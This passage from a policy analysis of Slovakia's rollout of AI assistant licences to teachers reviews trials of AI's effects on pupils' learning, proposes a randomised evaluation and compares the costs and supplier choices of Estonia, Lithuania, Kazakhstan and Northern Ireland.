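| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils with a textbook, but 17% lower in the exam. The hint-giving version avoided nearly all of that harm. Its users scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but no higher in the exam.

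Pupils most often asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", and its answers were correct only about half the time. The researchers concluded that copying did more damage than the wrong answers, because pupils skipped the work that would have taught them the method. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but greater accuracy would not stop pupils from copying and might tempt them to do it more.

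Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. If Slovakia surveyed pupils on whether AI helps them learn, the results could therefore be falsely reassuring.

The trial partly supports Drucker, since well-designed guidance prevented harm, but that guidance was built into the software. A pupil at home with a free ChatGPT account can ignore a teacher's advice and ask for the answer. Teachers could use their own licences to give pupils some of the same protection on paper, for example by having ChatGPT draft three hints for each problem, correcting the hints and handing them out one at a time.

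### What may happen over two years

In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported that no long-term studies had shown how generative AI affects learning. Three months later, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reported on a study that followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. By June 2025, about 80% of the pupils said they used generative AI.

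Six months after pupils started using it, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes, down from 64. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Entrance exam scores also fell, by 24% for upper secondary school and 18% for university, but they took about two years to fall that far.

Most of the damage was among the 81% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that a chatbot did the work. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results.

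The researchers compared changes in the scores of pupils who took up AI with changes among those who never did, but they did not assign pupils to the two groups at random. If some pupils turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, part of the fall in their scores would have happened anyway.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations would move a pupil ranked in the middle of 100 down to about 92nd place. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging many subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the loss is about half as large when measured within each subject. That would still put the pupil in about 76th place. The true loss is probably smaller, but the Turkish experiment also found a loss.

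A licence could help Slovak teachers most by showing them which homework ChatGPT can do for pupils. A history teacher can paste an assignment into ChatGPT, get a good answer in ten seconds and decide to have pupils write it in class instead. However, teachers can also do this with a free account.

### When an adult guides the sessions

The most encouraging evidence for guided use comes from a World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). Its pupils used Copilot, which was almost certainly the first tool that Slovak teachers received. The researchers chose pupils by lot from volunteers, typically aged 15, at nine state schools in Benin City. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks, working in pairs at a computer.

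Teachers had three days of training and a guide for each session. They gave pupils a prepared first request, which told Copilot to act as a tutor, and then walked around to keep them on task.

At the end, pupils who had won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not, enough to move a pupil ranked in the middle of 100 up about nine places. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their schools' regular English exam. That result is valuable because the exam covered the whole year's material and the schools ran it independently.

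But the comparison group got no extra sessions. Up to 18 hours of supervised English practice might have helped pupils even with an ordinary workbook, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Copilot.

Many pupils also dropped out. Only 64% of those who won a place and 50% of the others took the final test. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for the dropouts, but it fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. They calculated that the gain equalled 1.5 to 2 years of normal schooling, but that figure may reflect slow progress in an ordinary year as much as the effect of Copilot.

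The trial supports giving Slovak teachers training and ready-made lesson guides, but it provides little evidence about a licence that only the teacher uses. Pupils from better-off homes and those with better earlier marks gained the most, so even a successful scheme could widen the gaps that the ministry's plan is supposed to narrow.

Adults can also learn with AI when they use it well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. All of them then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without AI. According to the paper's July version, students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the immediate test.

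In the October version, Contractor and Reyes report a smaller gain a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

This need not conflict with the harm found in the Turkish maths trial. The undergraduates with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and their test was about what they had read. The Turkish pupils used AI to skip practising the skills that the exam tested. A sensible classroom rule might be to let pupils use AI to understand a new topic but not to do exercises that build a skill.

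Good tutoring may also depend on choosing the right next problem. In a five-month programming course at ten secondary schools in Taipei, all pupils had an AI tutor, but an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the problems for only half of them. Those pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam than the others, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*. A general ChatGPT licence does not include such an algorithm, so Slovak teachers would have to choose the problems themselves.

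A school's choice among the four tools may matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that combines many studies, found no significant difference between AI platforms or between older and newer models. However, the review covers university students and could have missed modest differences.

### When only the teacher has the tool

The Turkish trial by Sungu and colleagues is the best guide to the Slovak scheme because the researchers gave teachers an AI assistant and then measured the effects on their pupils. Pupils' motivation fell slightly. Kirschner reports that among pupils of weaker teachers, exam results fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Falls of that size would move a middle-ranked pupil in a group of 100 down about five places in the exam and seven in confidence. The researchers found no reliable evidence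 of harm to pupils of stronger teachers.

Outside examiners set the exams, so stricter marking by the weaker teachers cannot explain the fall. But FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* explains that the researchers identified weaker teachers by their pupils' earlier marks. Some of these teachers may have been good but had difficult classes. If so, AI-made lessons may be a poor fit for struggling pupils, whoever teaches them.

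Teachers used about two-thirds of their conversations with the assistant to produce finished material, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The typical conversation contained only two requests. A Slovak teacher who asks for a worksheet, glances at it and prints it would be working similarly.

The trial lasted only one term. Kirschner notes that many pupils scored close to the maximum in the exams, which makes gains and losses harder to see. The trial also measured the combined effect of new materials, any time saved and any signal to pupils. The researchers did not test whether teachers with an AI tool become better at guiding pupils' own use, which is the part of Drucker's case that most needs evidence.

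During the trial, teachers who had used AI little before became more optimistic about its effect on learning, while those who had used it a lot became more pessimistic. Any feedback the ministry collects from Slovak teachers in the first few months may mostly reflect early optimism.

### What Slovakia plans to measure

The Slovak Ministry of Education says that STU and TUKE will study how AI tools affect university students' academic results, and that the project could become "internationally unique". If the universities compare students who have an AI tool with similar students who don't, they could show whether it helps people in their early twenties pass courses in subjects such as engineering. They have not published a study design, so it is unclear whether they will make this comparison.

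Even an excellent study of this kind would not measure school pupils' learning. STU and TUKE could still help with a school study, since the ministry is investing €12 million in AI centres at the two universities.

ICILS 2028, which the ministry plans to fund through the national project, tests how well pupils in their eighth year of school use computers to find, judge and communicate information. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), a research cooperative, runs it. Countries can add a test of computational thinking, which means planning and building computer-based solutions to problems.

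AI will be a large part of ICILS 2028. According to IEA's *ICILS—International Computer and Information Literacy Study*, pupils will judge AI-generated material for accuracy and cultural bias, and pupils and teachers will answer questions about their use of AI. Each country tests at least 150 schools. Slovakia also took part in 2023, so the ministry will be able to see whether eighth-graders' digital skills have improved since then and how they compare with those in other countries.

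The 2028 ICILS test cannot show whether the licences caused a change. By then, every Slovak school will have had access to AI tools for more than a year, and compulsory teaching about AI will have begun. If scores rise, nobody will be able to tell which of the two was responsible. Comparing pupils whose teachers use AI with pupils whose teachers don't would not settle the question, because teachers who use AI may be better with computers or work in better-equipped schools. ICILS also does not test history, biology or mathematics as school subjects, where a teacher's AI-made worksheets would have their effect.

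The results will also come after the ministry's plan for AI in schools ends in 2027. IEA's *ICILS 2028* schedules the main test in Europe for February to May 2028 and the results for 2029.

The national project also includes surveys of pupils' and staff's AI skills, attitudes and habits, both at the start and later on. In its proposal, the Slovak Ministry of Education admitted that no full national picture of AI use in schools existed. The surveys would fill that gap, but a first survey in 2027 would come too late to describe schools before the licences.

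The project still lacks an impact study, and the ministry has left the study's design open. It may ask the Research Institute for Child Psychology and Pathopsychology, among others, to carry out the study, depending on needs that come up during the project. This flexibility is a drawback because researchers need a comparison group before everyone has the tools.

### A trial that could answer the question

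The ministry could draw lots to decide when each school gets a tool. For example, half of the schools that have ordered ChatGPT could get it in January 2027 and the rest in September. In June, pupils in both groups would sit the same closed-book tests, answer questions about motivation and write a short argument without AI. Because the order would be random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a clear difference in June would be due to the earlier access.

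About 380 schools would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, similar in size to the effects in the Turkish teacher trial. This rough estimate assumes that each school tests 40 pupils, that a fifth of the variation in scores is between schools, and that schools' earlier results predict half of that between-school variation.

If only half the teachers in the early schools used ChatGPT, the average effect would halve to 0.05, and the ministry would need about 1,500 of the country's 2,800 primary and secondary schools to detect it. Getting teachers to use the tool would therefore be much cheaper than adding schools.

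The autumn rollout has already ruled out the most informative version of this trial, but others remain.

| What the ministry or schools decide by lot | What they would learn | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Which schools get any official AI tool first | The effect of the whole scheme | No, the first tool is already available |
| Which schools get ChatGPT first | The effect of adding ChatGPT where teachers can already use Copilot | Yes, if ChatGPT has not reached schools |
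| Which schools get teacher training first | Whether training makes the licences more useful to pupils | Yes |
| Which of a teacher's parallel classes gets AI-made materials | Whether the materials help or harm | Yes |

If schools got their ChatGPT licences at different times, comparing them would mostly show what the licences add to other AI tools, since many teachers in the waiting schools would have Copilot or a free ChatGPT account. That would still help the ministry decide whether to pay for a second tool.

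Drawing lots for training would be the best choice now. It would more directly test Drucker's claim about preparing teachers, and nobody would have to wait for a licence. The national project has places for only 1,000 staff, so some schools will have to wait for training anyway. The comparison could also run for two years, which is how long the losses in China took to reach their full size, while a ChatGPT trial that ended in September would miss such slow effects.

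Schools could run smaller trials themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes trials that English schools ran in biology, chemistry and physics. Some pupils revised with an AI tutor called Medly and others revised as usual. In Slovakia, a teacher with two parallel classes could toss a coin before each topic to decide which class gets the AI-made worksheets. If fifty teachers did this for ten topics each in a year, they would produce 500 comparisons. Both classes would have to take the same test afterwards, and someone other than the teacher should mark it.

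Comparing schools that ordered early with schools that ordered late would be easier but much less reliable, because head teachers who order early probably run different kinds of schools from those who order late.

### OpenAI's part in the research

OpenAI developed a method for studying learning, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains that software finds "learning moments" in conversations with ChatGPT, scores them against principles of good teaching and tracks each learner over time. Learners also take established tests of skills such as critical thinking and memory, and schools can add exam results. Researchers are testing the method with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia.

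The suite would have limited use in the Slovak scheme, because pupils without accounts have no conversations to analyse. It could show how teachers use ChatGPT, such as whether they revise or accept its first answer. Researchers could then compare these habits with pupils' exam results.

The best reason to involve OpenAI is that it holds detailed records that teachers could not reconstruct from memory, and it can repeat a study in several countries. Its engineers can also build two versions of a tool and give them to different groups at random, as researchers did in the Turkish maths trial.

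OpenAI has also published some unflattering results. It tested ChatGPT's study mode, which guides learners step by step, with more than 300 college students. Those who had it scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than students who used ordinary online resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* reasonably calls the evidence on AI and learning "early and mixed".

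OpenAI sells the product under study, so it might choose flattering questions, publish the good results first or stop a project that is going badly. It announced the results of the Slovak university survey without publishing the questions. In the same update, it promised to publish its findings from Estonia but made no such promise about Slovakia.

A few conditions would deal with most of this:

- The researchers publicly register their main measures and analysis before the trial starts, as Bastani and colleagues did, so that nobody can pick the best-looking result afterwards.
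- A university holds the data and may publish the results without approval from OpenAI or the ministry.
- Public money pays the researchers, while OpenAI provides usage records and technical help.
- Pupils take tests that OpenAI neither writes nor marks.
- A separate team reruns the analysis. A World Bank team did this for the Nigerian trial, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). Such a check can catch errors in the calculations but not a poor comparison group.

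The research agreement should also specify what OpenAI may do with Slovak data. OpenAI says its measurement system is meant to help improve its models, while Drucker promised that OpenAI would not use data from Slovak schools to train them. OpenAI could keep both commitments by using only the published findings to improve ChatGPT, but the agreement would have to include that limit.

The ministry also has an interest in the outcome, because it chose the tools and has publicly praised the pilot. If it runs the only evaluation, people will have reason to doubt a favourable result even if OpenAI had no part in the evaluation.

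## How does Slovakia's choice of suppliers compare with that of other countries?

Slovakia offers teachers AI tools from four suppliers, a wider choice than in Estonia, Kazakhstan or Lithuania. Estonia provides ChatGPT and Gemini, Kazakhstan provides ChatGPT, and Lithuania provides Copilot. Northern Ireland has not named its product. Having several suppliers gives the Slovak ministry some protection if one raises its price, but it helps individual schools less, because most will probably settle on one or two tools. Estonia and Lithuania also give pupils access, but nobody knows yet whether that improves their learning.

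### Five programmes compared

The table shows the latest known status of each programme. The Slovak price is from January because the price for schools is unknown.

| | Who gets access | Whose tools | Who runs it | Cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | About 80,000 teachers, plus specialist staff | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Mistral | Education ministry | About €78.50 per ChatGPT licence | Almost 150,000 licences ordered by 30 October, use unknown |
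| Estonia | Upper secondary teachers and pupils, with other schools joining in 2026/27 | OpenAI, Google | AI Leap, a foundation | €4 million for 2025/26 | 2,113 teachers and 5,705 pupils used ChatGPT in May |
| Kazakhstan | Educators in all 20 regions | OpenAI | Government, with OpenAI | Unknown | 44,000 active educators in the first month |
| Northern Ireland | All teaching staff | Not named | Department of Education | £10.7 million | Unknown |
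| Lithuania | 330,000 pupils and over 20,000 teachers | Microsoft | National Agency for Education | Over €1.7 million | Unknown |

Estonia's programme is the best documented. The government and private companies planned to run it through a joint foundation, starting with 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, according to THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools*. Teachers received paid versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2025, Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports. Pupils had to wait until late January 2026, because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December.

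In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Edu reached over 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers. Ivo Visak, who heads AI Leap, describes that month more fully in *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (2026).

| ChatGPT in Estonia, May 2026 | Pupils | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 |
| Opened one | 12,417 | 3,895 |
| Used it that month | 5,705 | 2,113 |
| Monthly users as a share of those invited | 29% | 41% |

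For pupils, OpenAI's "reach" is therefore close to the number invited, and more than three times the number who used the tool that month. AI Leap had wanted 60% of the people with an open account to use it each month. The figure was 54% for teachers and 46% for pupils.

These figures leave out Gemini, so they understate how many teachers use an official tool. Apolitical counts 3,523 weekly teacher users of the two products in March, up from 1,456 in December. That is slightly more than the number of teachers who had activated an account by then (71% of about 4,900), so the count probably includes some teachers twice because they use both tools.

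Slovakia can use the Estonian figures to estimate its budget. If Slovak teachers took up ChatGPT at the same rate, about 60,000 would open an account and 33,000 would use it in a given month. At the January price, a year would cost about €4.7 million if the state paid for every opened account, and about €2.6 million if it paid only for each month's users. Use could well be lower, because Slovak teachers can choose among four tools and most have had less training.

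Estonia's €4 million covers teacher training, a purpose-built app for pupils and a research study as well as licences. It comes to about €160 for each teacher and pupil in the first year. The ministry pays half, and private partners such as the telecoms company Telia pay the rest. A Slovak licence costs about half as much per person but comes without most of the extras.

According to OpenAI, over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan have completed AI-readiness training, more than the whole Slovak school teaching force. The Slovak national project aims to train 1,000. In the first month, 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million requests, or about 34 each. One or two requests per working day is a modest but believable level of use. First-month figures include people who were only trying out a new tool, and the only known source for these figures is OpenAI, which sells it.

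Northern Ireland announced its programme on 6 May 2026, six days before Drucker's press conference. The Department of Education's *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training for Northern Ireland* (2026) promises licences for all teaching staff, guidance for schools and training for every teacher. Teachers will get the tools through the IT service schools already use, so individual schools should have less to set up than in Slovakia. The programme's £10.7 million is around £500 for each of Northern Ireland's roughly 20,000 teachers, several times the Slovak price. The sum may cover several years, or the training as well as the licences, so it does not show that Northern Ireland is paying too much.

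Lithuania chose the cheapest option. When its National Agency for Education bought the usual software licences for schools, it added Copilot Chat, a simpler version of Microsoft's Copilot. According to *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Education, Science and Sport, the licences for teachers and schools cost over €1.7 million, and those for pupils were free. That is about €85 per teacher, close to the Slovak price for ChatGPT Edu alone, although the Lithuanian figure probably also covers the other Microsoft programs in the package.

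Only about 760 Lithuanian licences are for the full version of Copilot, which has more advanced functions such as data analysis. Buying a small number first is a sensible way to find out who needs the expensive features before paying for everyone's. Slovakia instead offers every teacher a paid version from the start and relies on payment by use to limit waste.

### Slovakia's agreements with Microsoft and Google

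Slovakia's agreements with Microsoft (July 2025) and Google (May 2026) are memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda normally set out what the two sides intend to do together and do not commit the state to buying anything.

In its 2025 plan, the Slovak Ministry of Education wanted Copilot and tools in Slovak from Microsoft. It also planned to work with the company to run training, develop a pilot AI assistant for teachers and translate lessons about AI for Minecraft Education, the school version of the building game. Michal Stachník, who runs Microsoft in Slovakia, called for a separate school subject on AI and cybersecurity, STVR reported. The ministry has instead spread most of this teaching across existing subjects.

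The clearest result of both agreements is that Copilot and Gemini were among the four tools on offer in October.

Estonia also looked for several suppliers. It first negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. It ended up with OpenAI and Google.

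Estonia also wanted a European tool. Riin Saadjärv, the Estonian ministry's head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap* that talks with Mistral had started but that its product could not yet do what Estonia wanted. Slovakia had Mistral on its list a year later. The product may have improved by then, but Slovakia also needed less from it, since it wanted a general assistant for adults rather than an app that would tutor teenagers without giving them the answers, as Estonia did.

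### The case against depending on one supplier

Critics of such programmes worry that the price will rise after a cheap first year. Once teachers have built their lessons and habits around a company's product, switching is inconvenient, so the company can charge schools more.

Margit Sutrop, professor of practical philosophy at the University of Tartu, and five co-authors made part of this case in an independent analysis of AI Leap. They listed rising costs, service outages and dependence on outside providers among its risks, according to *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), a report in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. They also warned that models made abroad may not take enough account of the Estonian curriculum and culture. To its credit, AI Leap commissioned the analysis itself, and it stresses on its website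 that the harms described will not necessarily happen.

A university lecturer writes in Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) that a tool freely available to teachers in spring may by autumn cost money, have new limits or be blocked by their school.

The Slovak ministry had a similar concern in its 2025 plan. It wanted schools not to depend only on foreign and commercial platforms, which some schools might be unable to afford, and proposed grants for developing AI tools in Slovakia. All four tools in the October offer are foreign and commercial, so the offer does not by itself advance that aim.

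None of these critics accuses OpenAI or Google of using low prices to lure users, but that is a reasonable inference from the companies' incentives. Slovakia paid about a third of the University of Georgia's listed price for ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI gained up to 20,000 trainee teachers and lecturers as users. Trainees who learn to plan lessons with ChatGPT may keep doing so throughout their careers. The January purchase illustrates the critics' fears better than the school offer does, because the trainees' free licences were for only one product.

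### How good is the reply?

According to AI Leap, a country can use foreign models and still control how they work in its schools. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak says the programme works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve the models' Estonian and their cultural accuracy. The institute has also started testing different models on Estonian language, culture and safety, and plans to add school subjects to the tests.

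Such tests help reduce dependence on a supplier because they show a buyer whether a cheaper or newer model is good enough to switch to. Slovakia could test its four tools with a few hundred questions in Slovak on history, grammar and chemistry, and have teachers mark the answers. The ministry would learn much more from this than from the companies' own descriptions.

However, a country can have control over quality and data without having control over price. OpenAI and Google agreed not to train their models on Estonian student data and to store it in agreed data centres, but those terms do not stop either company from charging more when the contract ends.

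Estonia's pupil app also creates some dependence on ChatGPT. The developers check the ChatGPT version against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it when it falls short. They would have to repeat much of this work if they switched models. Estonia has reduced this dependence by also working on a Gemini version.

AI assistants are easier to replace than most school software. They all take requests in ordinary language, so a teacher who can get a good quiz out of ChatGPT can probably get one out of Gemini on the first day. In a survey of nearly 800 Estonian teachers in spring 2026, most used ChatGPT and a third also used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Many evidently switch between the two already.

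Lithuania also shows that a state's purchase does not decide which tool teachers prefer. In a survey from before the Copilot licences, 95% of teachers used ChatGPT and only 18% used Copilot. (These are probably shares of the teachers who used AI, since only 68% did.) Many teachers had already formed a habit with free accounts, so the critics may overstate how much an official licence creates one. But the same figures weaken the case for offering a choice, because if nearly everyone picks ChatGPT, three alternatives on the list will do little to spread the risk.

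### Who gains from a choice of four?

The ministry gains the most, mainly when it renews a contract. Suppose 40,000 teachers use ChatGPT at €78.50 a year, for a total of €3.14 million, and OpenAI then triples the price to roughly what the University of Georgia lists. The bill rises to €9.42 million if everybody stays, but to €6.28 million if half of them move to a tool that still costs €78.50. OpenAI may also ask for less if it risks losing half its users.

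That protection depends on the contracts, and works best if the state can stop paying for a teacher who leaves and the four agreements do not all end in the same month. It is weaker if every supplier raises its price at once, which could happen if they have all been selling below cost. The ministry could then easily drop one product, but taking AI away from teachers who had come to rely on it would be much harder.

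Mistral adds a different kind of protection because it is the only one of the four companies based in Europe. If a trade dispute or a change in American law affected the other three, Slovak schools could switch to Mistral. That option is worth having even if few teachers choose Mistral now, provided that its models work well enough in Slovak for schoolwork.

In its proposal for the national project, the Slovak Ministry of Education rejected a fixed list of tools in favour of common teaching, ethical and legal conditions, which would make it easier for a new company to enter. But the October offer is a fixed list of four tools. A school that wanted a fifth would have to pay for it itself or win one of the planned AI vouchers.

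Schools have less choice in practice, because each tool needs its own accounts, privacy information for parents and some staff training. A head teacher with eight colleagues could reasonably decide that one tool is enough, which would leave the teachers with no choice. Lithuania explicitly proposes that each head decide which tools are permitted, by approving a list.

Copilot has an advantage because schools already use Microsoft accounts. A school could stop using Copilot immediately and lose little, but moving its email, documents and class folders away from Microsoft would take months. Most of a school's dependence on Microsoft therefore comes from these services. The ChatGPT licences did not cause this dependence, and it remains even when schools can choose among four assistants.

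Teachers can fairly easily prepare for a change of supplier by saving worksheets as Word files, which work whichever tool produced them. Saved chats and custom GPTs are harder to move. For example, a chemistry teacher might have built a custom GPT that turns textbook chapters into exercises at three levels. To move it to Gemini, the teacher would have to copy the instructions, upload the chapters again and check that the new exercises are as good. This might take an afternoon for one custom GPT, but a teacher with 20 of them would probably stay with ChatGPT.

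It helps to keep good requests and finished materials in the school's own folders, and to copy anything valuable out of the account before a licence ends. The ministry could ask the suppliers to guarantee a period for downloading chats and files after a contract ends. This would cost them little and would be more useful to a teacher than a fourth assistant to choose from.

### Teachers first, or pupils as well?

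Slovakia and Northern Ireland are giving AI tools only to teachers, and OpenAI's figures for Kazakhstan also cover only educators. Lithuania included pupils from the start, although its guidelines propose that pupils use AI only with the teacher's permission. Estonia gave teachers access about five months before pupils, partly because the law required it.

Estonia is keeping to that order as it expands. In 2026/27, it is to add 38,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers through the new 10th-grade intake and vocational schools. Up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which cover the first nine grades, are also to get tools and training, but their pupils will not yet have the app. Some people consider this too hesitant, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Visak accepts that basic-school pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

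The comparison shows that an official account does not by itself draw pupils away from ordinary ChatGPT. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the Estonian app's developers had found, before it reached schools, that students did not want it. The app asks questions where ordinary ChatGPT would give an answer. But a test with about 900 students in late 2025 went better than expected, and the students liked being asked questions.

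Enthusiasm had fallen by spring. In a survey of 182 pupils, average satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2. About 20% were keen to recommend the app, and the published score implies that nearly half were unlikely to. Pupils complained that it asked too many questions, that its Estonian-only setting was confusing in foreign-language lessons and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. The sample is small, and annoyed pupils may have been more likely to answer, but the low monthly use is consistent with their complaints.

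In the Turkish maths trial, the chatbot that gave only hints avoided nearly all the harm, but pupils used it in supervised lessons. At home, a pupil who wants to finish quickly will probably open a tool that just gives the answers. This is a problem for any country that wants to protect pupils' learning. If Slovakia later gives pupils accounts, teachers will probably have to build the app into lessons before many pupils use it.

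Results from Estonia also give some idea of what teachers do after a year with tools and training. Visak reports that 71% of teachers had changed homework because of AI by spring 2026, up from 66% the previous autumn, and that 31% had changed how they assess pupils, up from 29%. The shifts are small, and the two surveys had different numbers of respondents, so part of the change could be due to chance. Teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, about a third of the saving OpenAI reported for Slovak university staff.

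The five programmes cannot show whether giving access to teachers first is better for learning. The countries differ in their pupils' ages, their curricula and how much training teachers get, and their figures measure use over different periods. In Education Technology Society's podcast *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu discusses why Estonia's approach may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

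Estonia's trial examines how the app affects upper secondary pupils. Apolitical expected findings by the end of 2026, while Visak schedules interim results for the 2026/27 school year and full results for the year after. Even a clear success would not show whether ten-year-olds in Slovakia learn more when only their teacher has a licence.

Armas Riives, AI Leap's head of communications, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme encourages people to use AI wisely but that "nobody knows what is the 'wise' use of AI", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.
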